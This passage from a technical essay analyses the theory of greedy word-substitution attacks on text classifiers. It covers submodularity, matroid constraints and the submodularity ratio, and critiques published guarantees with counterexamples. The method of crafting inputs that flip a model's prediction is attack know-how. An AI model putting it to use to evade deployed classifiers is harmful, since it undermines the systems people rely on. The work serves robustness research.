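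T ≤ 1 + m* × ln(Δ/δ).

Laurence Wolsey proved a logarithmic bound of this kind in 1982. According to algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization*, his result covers any real-valued monotone submodular function and allows items to have different costs. In a text attack, the cost of a replacement could measure how much it alters the meaning, and greedy search would choose the replacement with the largest gain per unit of cost.

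In the three-word example, m* is 2, Δ is 3.5 and δ, the shortfall after two greedy steps, is 0.4. The bound is 1 + 2 × ln 8.75, or about 5.3, so greedy search needs at most five changes, and it actually needs three. The bound is weakest when the second-to-last change brings the score very close to the decision boundary, because δ is then tiny and the logarithm is large.

If all the features have equal value and the attacker has to raise every one of them, δ can't be smaller than one feature. *Set Cover (unweighted version)* gives the standard derivation for this case. With N things to cover, fewer than one remains after m* × ln N steps (rounded up), so none remains.

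Greedy search can fall short of the best solution by a logarithmic factor. Suppose a text has 30 equally valuable features, and flipping the label requires raising all of them. Two words raise 15 each, with no overlap, so two changes are enough. Four other words raise 16, 8, 4 and 2 features, also with no overlap among themselves, and each takes half of its features from each group of 15. Greedy search picks the word with 16 features first. The two 15-feature words can then add only seven each, so it picks the word with eight. They can then add three each, so it picks the word with four, and finally one each, so it picks the word with two. Greedy search makes four changes instead of two. Extending the same pattern to 1,022 features makes it use nine, while the best solution still needs two.

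The bound is also useful after a successful attack, when the attacker knows T, Δ and δ but not m*. If f is submodular, m* is at least (T − 1)/ln(Δ/δ). For example, if greedy search needed twelve changes and had a tenth of the margin left before the last one, m* is at least 11/ln 10, which is about 4.8, so no set of four changes could have flipped the label.

### One replacement per position

Most attacks choose position-replacement pairs and keep them fixed, so they work under a partition matroid constraint, which allows at most one pair per position. *Online Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint with Application to Learning Assignments* (2014) studies the same constraint for algorithms that assign items to a list of positions.

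A matroid is a rule about which sets are allowed that satisfies two conditions. First, removing items from an allowed set must leave an allowed set. Second, if one allowed set is larger than another, it must contain some item that we can add to the smaller one without breaking the rule. The position rule meets the second condition because a larger set of pairs uses more positions. At least one of those positions is unused in the smaller set, so we can add the pair at that position to the smaller set.

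Attackers also have a budget of m changes. The partition rule and this limit on size together form a single matroid. If one allowed set is smaller than another, it contains fewer than m pairs, so adding the larger set's pair for a free position keeps it within the budget. Greedy search is therefore guaranteed at least half of the best value, which is the bound for a single matroid. Dutta and colleagues mention the same combination as an example of two matroids, for which their general theorem guarantees only a third.

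Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that bound in 1978. For text, the argument works by matching every pair in the best set O with a different pair in the greedy set G. If both sets change the same position, match the two pairs that change it. Match the remaining pairs in any way. When greedy search chose its pair, the pair matched to it from O was still available, because its position was free. The greedy pair therefore gained at least as much as the other would have gained then, and by submodularity at least as much as the other would gain if added to the finished set G. Summing over all the matches gives

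f(G) − f(∅) ≥ f(G ∪ O) − f(G) ≥ f(O) − f(G).

The last step uses monotonicity. Rearranging shows that the greedy gain is at least half of the best gain.

Buchbinder and Feldman give an example with two items and two buyers in which greedy search achieves only half the best possible value. The example translates easily into text. Position 1 has two candidates: x, which raises feature a, and y, which raises feature b. Position 2 has one candidate, z, which also raises a. Both features are worth 1, and x adds an extra 0.01. Greedy search picks x first, for a gain of 1.01. It then can't use y because position 1 is taken, and z adds nothing because x has already raised a. The best choice, y with z, gains 2.

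A search over positions would avoid this mistake. After it opened both positions, computing f would involve comparing all combinations of replacements, and f would return the score for y with z. But computing f can require an exponential number of queries.

G ∪ O can contain two replacements for the same position, and no text corresponds to such a set. The proof of the one-half guarantee therefore also requires that f has a value for these sets and remains monotone and submodular when they are included. The best-subset score from *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* is one way to define those values. With that score, the attacker doesn't need the position rule, because f ignores surplus replacements. If f is also submodular, the 63% bound applies, but computing each value can again take an exponential number of queries.

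Greedy search finds the optimum of a modular function even under the position rule. *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) includes the classical result that greedy search finds the optimum of every linear function over a matroid. Matroids are the only rules with this property among those that allow every subset of an allowed set. Greedy search over pairs therefore solves the linear approximation to the attack exactly, and the loss of up to half comes from overlapping effects.

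### Continuous greedy

Călinescu and colleagues restored the 1 − 1/e guarantee for matroids with an algorithm called continuous greedy. Plain greedy search went wrong in the last example because it selected x outright at the first step. Continuous greedy instead gives each pair a probability that starts at zero and rises in many small steps.

At each small time step, the algorithm estimates how much each pair would add, on average, to a random set drawn using the current probabilities. It then finds the allowed set of pairs with the highest total estimated gain. If each position allows one replacement, the algorithm takes the best candidate at each position and keeps the m best positions. It slightly raises the probabilities of the chosen pairs and repeats. Buchbinder and Feldman show that the expected score always rises at a rate at least equal to its remaining distance from the best score,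 so by the end that distance is at most 1/e of its original size.

In the example with x, y and z, the algorithm first raises the probabilities of x and z. As the probability of z grows, x becomes less valuable because both raise the same feature, and the algorithm starts raising the probability of y instead. With very small steps, the final probabilities at position 1 are about 99% for y and 1% for x. The expected gain is about 1.99, compared with 1.01 for plain greedy search.

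The attacker still has to turn the probabilities into a single text. If there is no overall budget, the attacker can use Buchbinder and Feldman's method for assigning items to buyers, drawing one candidate for each position independently according to the final probabilities. For the class of functions they consider, this does not reduce the objective value on average. Under a budget of m, independent draws could change too many words, so the attacker needs a rounding method that satisfies all of the matroid's constraints.

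Continuous greedy needs many more evaluations of f than plain greedy search. For a text with 100 open positions, ten candidates for each and a budget of 20 replacements, plain greedy search over pairs needs 18,100 evaluations. If continuous greedy takes 100 time steps and averages over 100 random sets to estimate the gain of each of the 1,000 pairs, it needs about ten million. Some of the random sets will also contain two replacements for the same position, so the attacker has to decide how to score them. Dutta and colleagues describe methods of this type as mainly of theoretical interest and recommend greedy algorithms for large problems.

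### When a change can do harm

The 63% and 50% guarantees both require f to be monotone. A function over pairs may not be monotone if the search has to apply every replacement in the set.

Buchbinder and Feldman show how badly greedy search can do in this case. In a text version of their example, every replacement but one adds 1 to the score, as long as the remaining one is absent. When that one is present, the total is 2, whatever else has changed. The function is submodular, and greedy search takes this replacement first because 2 is more than 1, after which no further change can raise the score. With a budget of ten, greedy search finishes at 2, while the best set reaches 10, and the ratio gets worse as the budget grows. Stopping early doesn't help, because the mistake is made at the first step.

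An algorithm called Random Greedy often avoids the trap by picking at random from the m most valuable items at each step. For non-negative submodular functions with only a limit on size, its average result is at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best value. This guarantee applies to the value of f, not the gain over the unaltered text, so it suits probabilities but not logits.

Dutta and colleagues' survey lists the strongest guarantees and the proven limits for each case:

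| Function | Constraint | Simple greedy method | Best guarantee so far | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | At most m items | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Monotone | One matroid | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Not monotone | At most m items | 37% (Random Greedy) | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Not monotone | One matroid | 25% (greedy on a random sample) | 40.1% | 47.8% |

The last row is closest to the search that attackers usually run, where the items are pairs, each position allows one replacement, and a harmful change cannot be ignored. Plain greedy search has no fixed guarantee in this setting, even if the function is submodular.

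## Classifiers for which the objective is proved submodular

The 63% and 50% guarantees require the objective to be submodular. Lei and colleagues tried to prove this for two simplified neural networks, one convolutional and one recurrent. The recurrent theorem is correct, but the convolutional theorem is false as stated. It fails when a word has two or more candidate replacements or when the attacker can change two words in the same window. A weaker version is true and applies to the kind of search that attackers usually run.

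### A convolutional network with max-pooling

A word-level convolutional network scores a text in three steps. First, each filter computes a number for every window of h neighbouring words. It multiplies the word vectors by its weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function such as ReLU. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest number. Finally, the network multiplies each maximum by an output weight and adds up the results.

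Theorem 1 of Lei and colleagues states that f is submodular for such a network under four conditions:

- The target score is the raw weighted sum, with no softmax or dropout (a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network).
- The windows don't overlap.
- No output weight is negative.
- No replacement lowers the response of any filter.

The invented scores for "film" and "plot" in the short review fit a network like this with one-word windows. Suppose one filter responds to admiring language, giving 0.8 for "picture" and 0.5 for "storyline". A second filter gives 0.2 for "storyline", and every other response is 0. If both output weights are 1, changing "film" to "picture" gains 0.8, and changing "plot" to "storyline" gains 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Making both changes gains only 1.0, because max-pooling keeps the first filter's 0.8 and discards its 0.5.

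The proof starts from a single filter with one-word windows. Let M(S) be the filter's maximum after the attacker has replaced the words in S. If the next replacement has a response of r, it raises the maximum by r − M(S) when r is larger than M(S), and otherwise leaves it unchanged. M(S) never decreases as S grows, so this gain never increases, which makes the maximum submodular. The score is a sum of the filters' maxima with non-negative weights, so it is submodular too. *CAR* (2026), a paper on pruning the image tokens that a model processes, uses the same argument for its selection score, which is also a weighted sum of maxima.

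### What the conditions rule out

If an output weight is negative, two changes that each gain nothing alone can raise the objective together. Suppose the replacement for word 1 raises filter A by 1, the replacement for word 2 raises filter B by 1, and both also raise filter N by 1. A and B have output weights of 1, and N has a weight of −1. Either change alone gains 1 − 1 = 0, but both together gain 2 − 1 = 1, because max-pooling applies the penalty from N only once.

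The same thing can happen if a replacement lowers a filter's activation. Suppose word 1 is the only word that activates filter B, and its replacement activates A instead. The gain from A cancels the loss from B. Replacing word 2 with a word that activates B gains nothing while word 1 also activates it. Making both changes leaves A and B active, for a gain of 1, although neither change gains anything on its own.

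The example of "dull" and "terrible" violates both conditions. Suppose a filter with a negative output weight responds to harsh words, and either word alone lowers the score by 1.4. With max-pooling, the penalty remains until the attacker has replaced both words. If each replacement also adds 0.1 through other filters, the single gains are 0.1 and the joint gain is 1.6, as in the first table for the short review. Theorem 1 therefore covers attacks that add evidence for the wrong label, but not attacks that have to remove evidence for the right one.

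The condition on lowering filters is stricter than necessary. If a word that the attacker never changes already gives a filter its maximum, replacing other words can lower the filter's response to them without affecting the score.

The condition on windows, on the other hand, is too weak to guarantee submodularity. Lei and colleagues prove the result for one-word windows and say that longer windows are essentially the same as long as they don't overlap. Suppose a text has two non-overlapping windows of two words each, and a single filter gives 0 for the first window and 1 for the second. Replacing either word in the first window raises that window's response by 1. Either change alone leaves the maximum at 1, but both together raise it to 2. The objective is therefore not submodular, even though each word has just one candidate and the network meets all four conditions.

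The proof requires each window to contain at most one word that the attacker can change. Windows can overlap as long as this holds. For three-word windows that move along one word at a time, the changeable words would have to be at least three words apart. The attacker could instead treat a whole window as one position, but each combination of replacements within the window would then count as a separate candidate.

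### Two candidates for the same word

Theorem 1 allows any number of candidates per word, but it can fail with two. Take a network with one-word windows and five filters, A to E, all with output weights of 1 and responses of 0 to the original text. The attacker can change three words:

- Word 1 has two candidates. The first raises A and B by 1 and E by 0.9. The second raises C and D by 1.
- Word 2 has one candidate, which raises A by 1.
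- Word 3 has one candidate, which raises B by 1.

No replacement lowers any filter, so this network satisfies every condition of the theorem. The values of f are:

| Positions open to change | Best candidate for word 1 | Filters raised | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | A, B, E | 2.9 |
| 1 and 2 | second | A, C, D | 3.0 |
| 1 and 3 | second | B, C, D | 3.0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | second | A, B, C, D | 4.0 |

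Adding word 2 to {1} increases f by 0.1, but adding it to {1, 3} increases f by 1. Since {1} is a subset of {1, 3}, submodularity requires the second increase to be no larger than the first, so f isn't submodular.

This happens because the best replacement for word 1 depends on which other words can change. If only word 1 can change, its first candidate is best. Once word 2 can also change, the attacker can get A from word 2 and use word 1 for C and D, but loses 0.9 by switching. Allowing word 3 to change afterwards requires no further switch, so the attacker keeps the whole gain.

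The proof goes wrong when it computes the marginal gain of a new position. That gain is the difference between two maxima, the best score with the new position open and the best score without it. Lei and colleagues replace it with the maximum of the differences, which is the most that the new replacement could add to any single choice of the earlier replacements. This maximum can be larger than the true gain. In the example, replacing word 2 adds 1 to the score of the text that uses the second candidate for word 1, so the maximum of the differences is 1. But that text wasn't the best one available before word 2 was open, and f rises by only 0.1.

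The greedy guarantee can also fail, as another network with one-word windows shows. Word 1 can raise either filters A, B and C or filters D and E. Words 2, 3 and 4 raise A, B and C respectively. These five filters are worth 1 each. Words 5, 6 and 7 each raise a different minor filter worth 0.01. The budget is four.

Greedy search on the exact f opens word 1 first, for a gain of 3. Opening word 2 then adds nothing, because the attacker can have either A, B and C or A, D and E, and both are worth 3. Words 3 and 4 add nothing for the same reason. Greedy search therefore uses its other three changes on words 5, 6 and 7 and gains 3.03 in total. Changing words 1 to 4 would have gained 5. Greedy search gets 60.6% of that, whereas the theorem would guarantee 68.4% for a budget of four and 63% for any budget. Longer versions of this example, with r filters in the first group and r − 1 in the second,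 lower this share towards one half.

Nobody appears to have published a correction. Both the April 2019 revision of Lei and colleagues' preprint and the proceedings version contain the faulty step. *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2026), a paper on attacks against data summarisation, still cites the submodularity result without mentioning a problem.

### The version that holds

The theorem is true if each word has one candidate and no window contains two changeable words. No replacement lowers the score in this case, so the best text for a set S replaces every word in S with its only candidate. The argument about M(S) then applies directly, and greedy search is guaranteed at least 63% of the best gain.

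An attacker with several candidates per word could restore the 63% guarantee by keeping only one for each word before the search starts. The guarantee would then be relative only to the best text that the remaining candidates can produce. In the five-filter example with a budget of three, keeping the first candidate for word 1 limits the gain to 2.9, while keeping the second allows a gain of 4. It may not be obvious in advance which candidate to keep.

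The attacker can keep all the candidates by searching over pairs of a position and a replacement. For any set of pairs P, let F(P) be the sum of each filter's maximum over the original words and all the replacements in P, weighted by the output weights. If P contains two replacements for the same position, F includes both, even though no text could contain both. F is a weighted sum of maxima, so it is monotone and submodular. When P has at most one pair per position, F(P) equals the network's score for the resulting text, provided again that no window contains two changeable words.

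By the matroid bound, greedy search over pairs therefore achieves at least half of the best possible gain. In the five-filter example with a budget of three, it picks the first candidate for word 1 and can't improve on 2.9, which is 72.5% of the best possible gain. Greedy search on the exact f reaches 4 but can need far more queries. In general, it can't guarantee more than about half either, as the seven-word example shows.

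Allowing several candidates at a position does not affect submodularity if one of them raises every filter's response at least as much as the others do. The attacker then never needs the others, so the position behaves as if it had one candidate. This would be unusual with many filters, but it always happens with a single filter, because one of the candidates must produce the highest response.

### A recurrent network with one hidden unit

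A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a hidden state, which summarises everything it has read so far. Theorem 2 of Lei and colleagues concerns a network whose hidden state is a single number. If uₜ is the contribution of word t (its vector multiplied by the network's input weights, plus a constant), the hidden state after that word is

hₜ = φ(w·hₜ₋₁ + uₜ),

and the target score is y·h_T, where T is the last word. The theorem states that f is submodular if w and y are positive and the activation φ is non-decreasing and concave.

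Lei and colleagues call the result surprising because the words enter the calculation at different times and their effects can't be separated. For a two-word example, let w = y = 1 and φ(z) = 1 − e^(−z), with the hidden state starting at 0, and suppose both original words contribute 0 and both replacements contribute 1.

| Words changed | Hidden state after word 1 | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
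| 1 | 0.632 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.632 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.632 | 0.804 |

Changing word 1 adds 0.469 by itself but 0.172 if word 2 has already changed. Changing word 2 adds 0.632 by itself but 0.336 after word 1 has changed.

The first step in the general proof is to find the best candidate for each position. The score never falls when any uₜ rises, because w and y are positive and φ is non-decreasing. The best candidate is therefore the one with the largest contribution, whatever the attacker changes elsewhere. If no candidate contributes more than the original word, the attacker keeps the original. Having several candidates per word does not complicate the proof here, because the network reduces each word to one number, so the candidates rank in the same order in every context.

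By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to uₜ is the product of y, a power of w, and the slopes of φ at step t and every later step. Replacing any other word raises the input to φ at some of these steps and lowers it at none. Since φ is concave, its slope at those steps stays the same or falls. All the factors are non-negative, so their product can't rise, and changing word t afterwards adds no more to the score than it would have before.

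Lei and colleagues prove the same result without derivatives, so their proof also covers activation functions that are not differentiable everywhere. Their lemma shows that raising an intermediate hidden state by a fixed amount has no larger effect on the output when the attacker has replaced more words. They then use concavity again to handle the words that come before the new position.

The last lines of their proof repeat the mistaken exchange of maxima from Theorem 1. In the two-word example, with word 1 already open, the exchange would give word 2 a marginal gain of 0.632, but the correct gain is 0.336. The theorem doesn't depend on this step. Each position has a fixed best candidate, so for each set of positions one text attains the maximum, and the inequality they have already proved for individual texts is enough.

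If w is negative, the result can fail. One example is a three-word network with w = −1, y = 1 and φ(z) = min(z, 1), which is non-decreasing and concave. If the hidden state starts at 0 and the words contribute 0, 2 and 0, the hidden states are 0, 1 and −1. Raising the first contribution to 1 leaves the final state at −1, and so does lowering the second to 1. Making both changes gives hidden states of 1, 0 and 0, so the score rises by 1.

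A larger hidden state brings back the problem with multiple candidates, because one replacement might raise the first hidden unit most and another the second, and the better choice could depend on the rest of the text. With one candidate per position, the chain-rule argument extends to any number of units, provided that all the weights between hidden units and on the output are non-negative and each replacement raises the input to every unit or leaves it unchanged. The sensitivity of the score is then a sum over all the paths from the changed word to the output. Each path contributes a product of weights and slopes, which cannot rise as the attacker changes more words. With several candidates, summing the contributions of all the pairs of position and replacement in a set gives a monotone submodular function over pairs, so the guarantee of one half applies.

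### The networks that were attacked

Lei and colleagues tested their attack on a convolutional network and an LSTM, and wrote that these models echo their theoretical analysis. Both have the same general design as the models in the theorems, but neither meets the theorems' conditions.

The convolutional network used three-word windows, and the attack could change up to 20% of the words, however close together they were, with up to 15 candidate replacements for each. The attack screened candidates for similarity of meaning and for how natural the resulting text was, but not for their effect on the network's filters. If a replacement were equally likely to raise or lower the output of each of 100 filters, independently, the chance that it lowered none of them would be about one in 10³⁰. Filter outputs in a trained network are correlated, so the real chance could be much higher, but an attack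 would still have to reject most ordinary synonyms to ensure that no replacement lowered any filter's output.

The network's output weights are also very unlikely to be all non-negative. With two labels, the prediction depends on the difference between their scores, and a filter's weight in this difference is its weight for the wrong label minus its weight for the right one. Reversing the direction of the attack reverses the sign of every such weight, so the condition can hold for attacks towards both "positive" and "negative" only if all these weights are zero and no filter affects the prediction. A developer could force the weights for each label's score to be non-negative, possibly reducing accuracy, but the differences between them could still be negative.

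Rewriting sentences causes a further difficulty because, as Lei and colleagues note, a paraphrase usually changes the number of words. Inserting one word near the start of a text shifts all the later words, and if the windows don't overlap, those words can be grouped with different neighbours. One change can then alter the filters' responses to sentences the attacker hasn't touched.

The LSTM had 512 hidden units rather than one, and it had gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the signals passing through the network. If one replacement raises a signal from 0 to 1 and another raises its gate from 0.01 to 0.99, the first adds 0.01 when made alone and 0.99 when made after the second. The network in Theorem 2 has no multiplication of this kind, since each word only adds to the hidden state.

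Even a simple recurrent network with one unit would usually fail the condition on φ. ReLU is convex, not concave. If its input starts at −1 and two changes add 1 each, its output stays at 0 after the first and rises to 1 after the second. Tanh and the sigmoid, the curve that converts a logit into a probability, are concave only for non-negative inputs. Theorem 2 still applies if the inputs stay in the range where the activation is concave, but a trained network has no particular reason to keep them there. (In the convolutional theorem, the shape of the activation doesn't matter if each window has at most one changeable word, because the activation then never combines two changes.)

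Liu and colleagues checked how often the objective is submodular for trained classifiers. They took 100 texts from each of three datasets: news articles classified by a word-level convolutional network, short film-review sentences classified by a bidirectional LSTM, and longer film reviews classified by BERT. Only one of the 300 texts, a short review sentence, had a submodular objective. They used probabilities as the target score and applied every replacement in a set, so their objective differs from the f in the two theorems. A text fails the test if a marginal gain increases even slightly, so a text that fails may still have diminishing returns in most cases. But the result shows that exact submodularity is rare for the classifiers and objectives that attackers work with.

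### Attention

BERT and other transformers process text with attention. For each word, an attention layer assigns weights to the words in the text and uses them to average the information those words carry. Changing one word can alter the weight another receives, so changes can multiply each other's effects, much as they do in an LSTM. Suppose changing word 1 raises the weight on word 2 from 1% to 99%, and changing word 2 raises the value it carries from 0 to 1. If all other values are 0, changing word 2 adds 0.01 to the average when word 1 is unchanged and 0.99 when word 1 has been changed.

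This example rules out a theorem for all attention networks. A theorem might still be possible for those with restricted weights, but nobody seems to have proved one for attacks on text classifiers. *H2O* (2023), a paper on making language models generate text more efficiently, argues that attention has diminishing returns because a new token adds less information when earlier tokens already cover the same concepts. This is an intuition about which tokens are worth keeping, and it doesn't show how a classifier's score responds when an attacker replaces words.

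Other work relies on a property weaker than submodularity. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives a guarantee for greedy selection of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but it assumes that the objective is monotone and approximately submodular rather than proving it. Bao and colleagues' result is closer to the attack setting. For classifiers with categorical inputs, they derive a lower bound on the submodularity ratio, which measures how far the sum of the separate gains from a group of changes can fall short of their joint gain.

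## When returns diminish only approximately

Greedy search can keep a guarantee when a function violates diminishing returns, as long as the violations are limited. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) introduced the submodularity ratio, γ, to measure these violations. The paper is about choosing variables for a linear regression, but the definition works for any monotone set function.

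Suppose the attacker has changed the positions in L and is considering a further set of positions, A. The ratio for these two sets is

(the sum of f(L ∪ {v}) − f(L) over all v in A) / (f(L ∪ A) − f(L)).

The numerator adds up what each member of A would gain on its own, and the denominator is what they gain together. γ is the smallest ratio over all L inside the greedy set and all A of at most m positions outside L. If f is submodular, the separate gains add up to at least the joint gain, so no ratio is below 1. For a monotone function, γ also can't exceed 1, because a single position has a ratio of 1. In the short review, softening "dull" or "terrible" alone gains 0.1, and softening both gains 1.6. The ratio is 0.2/1.6, so γ is at most 0.125.

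### The weaker bound

The proof of the 63% bound used submodularity once, to show that adding the whole best set O to the greedy set gains no more than the sum of the separate gains. In general the joint gain is at most 1/γ times that sum. Each greedy step therefore closes at least γ/m of the remaining gap instead of 1/m, and after m steps greedy search has achieved at least

1 − (1 − γ/m)^m ≥ 1 − e^(−γ)

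of the best gain. Das and Kempe proved this for regression.

Bian, Buhmann and colleagues tightened Das and Kempe's bound in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) by adding a generalised curvature α, the largest share of its gain that a position can lose when other positions change. Their guarantee is (1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ)), which equals Das and Kempe's bound when α is 1 and rises to γ as α approaches 0.

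| γ | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 78.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 44.2% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Low curvature raises the bound when γ is near 1 but hardly at all when γ is small. For every α and every γ above zero, Bian and colleagues construct a function on which greedy search does exactly as badly as their bound allows, so a better proof couldn't raise these figures.

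On most functions, greedy search does better than its worst-case bound. For the short review with a budget of three, γ ≤ 0.125 means that the bound guarantees at most 12% of the best possible gain, but greedy search gained 1.1 out of a possible 2.4, or 46%. The bound is low because a single pair of words that badly violates diminishing returns sets γ for the whole text, even if returns diminish for all the other words.

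Extra changes raise the guarantee more slowly when returns diminish only approximately. With ℓ steps the guarantee is 1 − e^(−γℓ/m), so at γ = 0.1 greedy search needs ten times the budget to guarantee 63%. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, add that γ can fall as the greedy set grows, in which case the guarantee need not approach 100%. The bound on the smallest flipping set also weakens, to T ≤ 1 + (m*/γ) × ln(Δ/δ). In the earlier example, greedy search needed twelve changes, and submodularity ruled out a flip with four or fewer. If γ were 0.5, the same attack would rule out only flips with one or two changes.

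The value of γ also depends on the unit of the target score. For the text that started at a logit of −4, with three changes that each add exactly 2, γ is 1 in logits. In probability, each change alone gains 0.101 and all three together gain 0.863, so γ is 0.35. The guarantee for a budget of three then drops to 31%, even though greedy search is optimal here in either unit.

These results assume only a limit on the number of changes. Attackers who search over pairs of position and replacement must also make at most one replacement per position. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026) notes that almost all work on the submodularity ratio covers only the simple limit. With the added rule, greedy search is guaranteed at least half of the best possible value when γ = 1. *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids* (2026) shows that for any fixed γ below 1, the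 worst-case share falls towards zero as the number of permitted changes grows, at least as fast as one over the square root of that number.

### Two changes that work only together

Greedy search has no guarantee when γ = 0. For example, suppose softening either of two harsh words alone changes nothing, but softening both flips the label. The separate gains add up to zero, so the ratio γ is zero however large the joint gain is.

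If the review has 50 open positions and no single change has any effect, all 50 tie at the first step of greedy search. If the search breaks the tie at random, it picks one of the two harsh words 4% of the time, and only then can it find that changing the other flips the label. If changing some third word gains even 0.01, greedy search changes that word first and, with a budget of two changes, never flips the label. An attacker who tried all 1,225 pairs would find the pair that does.

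A proof that γ stays well above zero for real classifiers would exclude such cases. In *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (2020), Yutong Wang, Yufei Han and colleagues try to give such a proof based on the classifier's smoothness.

### From smoothness to a bound on γ

Wang and colleagues build on work by Elenberg and colleagues, who studied how to choose the inputs of a statistical model. The score of a set of inputs is the best fit the model can achieve with them over all possible values of their coefficients. This score has the same form as f.

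Elenberg and colleagues assume that the fit is a concave function of the coefficients, with downward curvature between μ and M in every direction they consider. Let G² be the sum of the squared gradients over the inputs in A. Since the curvature is at least μ, adding all of A gains at most G²/(2μ). Since it is at most M, moving one coefficient by its gradient divided by M gains at least its squared gradient divided by 2M. The separate gains add up to at least G²/(2M), and dividing this lower bound by the upper bound on the gain from adding all of A gives γ ≥ μ/M.

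The second half of this argument needs steps of exactly the right size. A coefficient can move by 0.3, but an attacker can't replace 30% of a word. Let s and t describe two possible replacements, with 0 for the original word and 1 for the new one, and suppose the target score is

s + t − s² − t² + st.

This function is smooth and strictly concave, with μ = 1 and M = 3, so the formula gives γ ≥ 1/3. If s and t could take any value, moving either one to 0.5 would gain 0.25, and moving both to 1 would gain 1. The ratio would be (0.25 + 0.25)/1 = 0.5, which is consistent with the theorem of Elenberg and colleagues. But with whole replacements, changing either word alone gains 1 − 1 = 0 and changing both gains 1, so the true γ is zero.

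Wang and colleagues' first theorem applies the μ/M bound to this kind of all-or-nothing change, so it is false as stated. Bao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, later let the yes/no indicators take any value between 0 and 1 to compute gradients. This is a reasonable way to shortlist promising changes, but fractional values don't correspond to any text.

The theorem also covers classifiers that are not concave, for which μ is zero or negative. The bound then becomes γ ≥ 1/(2ψM), where ψ = 1 + k²|μ|/(2G²) and k is the number of changes. This version fails even for a linear classifier. A linear function doesn't bend, so μ = 0, ψ = 1, and M can be any positive number. Choosing M = 0.1 gives γ ≥ 5, but a linear function has γ = 1.

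### Recurrent networks, and whether anyone can compute the bound

For recurrent networks with tanh or sigmoid units, Wang and colleagues turn the non-concave case into a formula that needs only the gradient at the original input. If g is the sum of the absolute gradients over the changed entries and q is the sum of their squares, the lower bound for tanh is

m²g / (4(2 + g)(2 + g + q)).

For the sigmoid, each 2 inside the brackets becomes a 1. An attacker with white-box access could calculate this in one backward pass. The table gives the results when every changed entry has a gradient of 0.1.

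| Budget m | Lower bound on γ, tanh | Lower bound on γ, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 20.8 |

For a budget of one, γ is 1, so the bound is correct but useless. For larger budgets the bound soon exceeds 1, although γ can't exceed 1 for a monotone function. The bound also rises with the budget, while γ can't, because a larger budget means taking the minimum over more sets. The formula can't work in general because a gradient at the original input doesn't measure how two replacements interact.

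Calculating μ and M directly would be no easier than the original problem. They are extremes over all pairs of altered inputs within k changes of each other and of the original, and the number of such pairs grows exponentially with k. Sampling pairs would underestimate M and overestimate μ, making the classifier look more regular than it is. The definitions also require a continuously differentiable function, which excludes ReLU networks.

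Wang and colleagues also claim that a recurrent network with only positive weights has a submodular objective, because its score is then strictly concave. The function of s and t above shows that strict concavity isn't enough, and Elenberg and colleagues point out that their own method can't prove submodularity, since μ/M is at most 1. The proof by Lei and colleagues still holds for a network with one hidden unit and a concave activation, but it doesn't extend to the LSTMs in Wang and colleagues' experiments. An LSTM's gates can make the combined effect of two changes larger than the sum of their separate effects, even when all the weights are positive.

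### The experiment on intrusion and health records

Wang and colleagues attacked classifiers for records of computer intrusions and patients' health. The intrusion records came from security software on 242,467 devices. Each lists 20 steps of an intrusion, with 1,103 possible actions at each step, and the classifier predicts whether the next action will be one of two especially dangerous ones. The health records came from 7,314 patients, with up to 200 visits each and 4,130 possible diagnosis codes, and the classifier predicts heart failure. The team altered the intrusion records by replacing actions and the health records by adding or deleting codes.

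For each dataset they trained a standard LSTM, an LSTM with only positive weights, and a noisy LSTM in which they replaced every weight below −1 with a random positive number. They allowed up to an hour per record for their full greedy search, which reconsiders earlier changes at each step, and up to a minute for the faster searches. One of the faster searches, their own method, uses gradients to shortlist changes. The table shows the average number of changes needed to give the wrong label a probability of 0.5, with a shortlist of four for the gradient method.

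| | Standard | Noisy | Positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intrusion records | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.887 |
| Accuracy, health records | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| Full greedy search, intrusion records | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Full greedy search, health records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faster search, intrusion records | 1.71 | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| Faster search, health records | 1.92 | 2.96 | 1.44 |

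Forcing the weights to be positive lowered accuracy by seven percentage points on the intrusion records and by almost nothing on the health records. Wang and colleagues conclude that the positive-weight model is the easiest to attack, as their theory predicts. Results from the faster search support this conclusion on both datasets, as do results from a search that picks its shortlist at random. On the health records, with a shortlist of four, the random-shortlist search succeeded against 48% of the positive-weight model's predictions and 14% of the standard model's.

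But full greedy search flipped nearly every record with one change, whichever model it attacked. The first greedy step tries every possible one-word change, so it finds a flip if one exists, whatever the value of γ. The guarantee for several steps therefore mattered for few records. The models differed mainly under searches that used less computation, which may mean that more single changes work against the positive-weight model, or that such changes are easier to find from its gradients. On the intrusion records, the less accurate model may also have had more predictions close to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues didn't measure γ, so their results can't separate these explanations from submodularity.

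Neither dataset is text, and the attacks had far more freedom than a word substitution usually does. An intrusion record allows 20 × 1,102 = 22,040 single replacements, and the team left it to later work to check whether an altered record still made sense. Under the strict synonym limits of Ebrahimi and colleagues, one or two changes rarely flipped a film review. Most attacks on text under such limits need several changes, and the value of γ would matter for those attacks.

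### Measuring it on a text classifier

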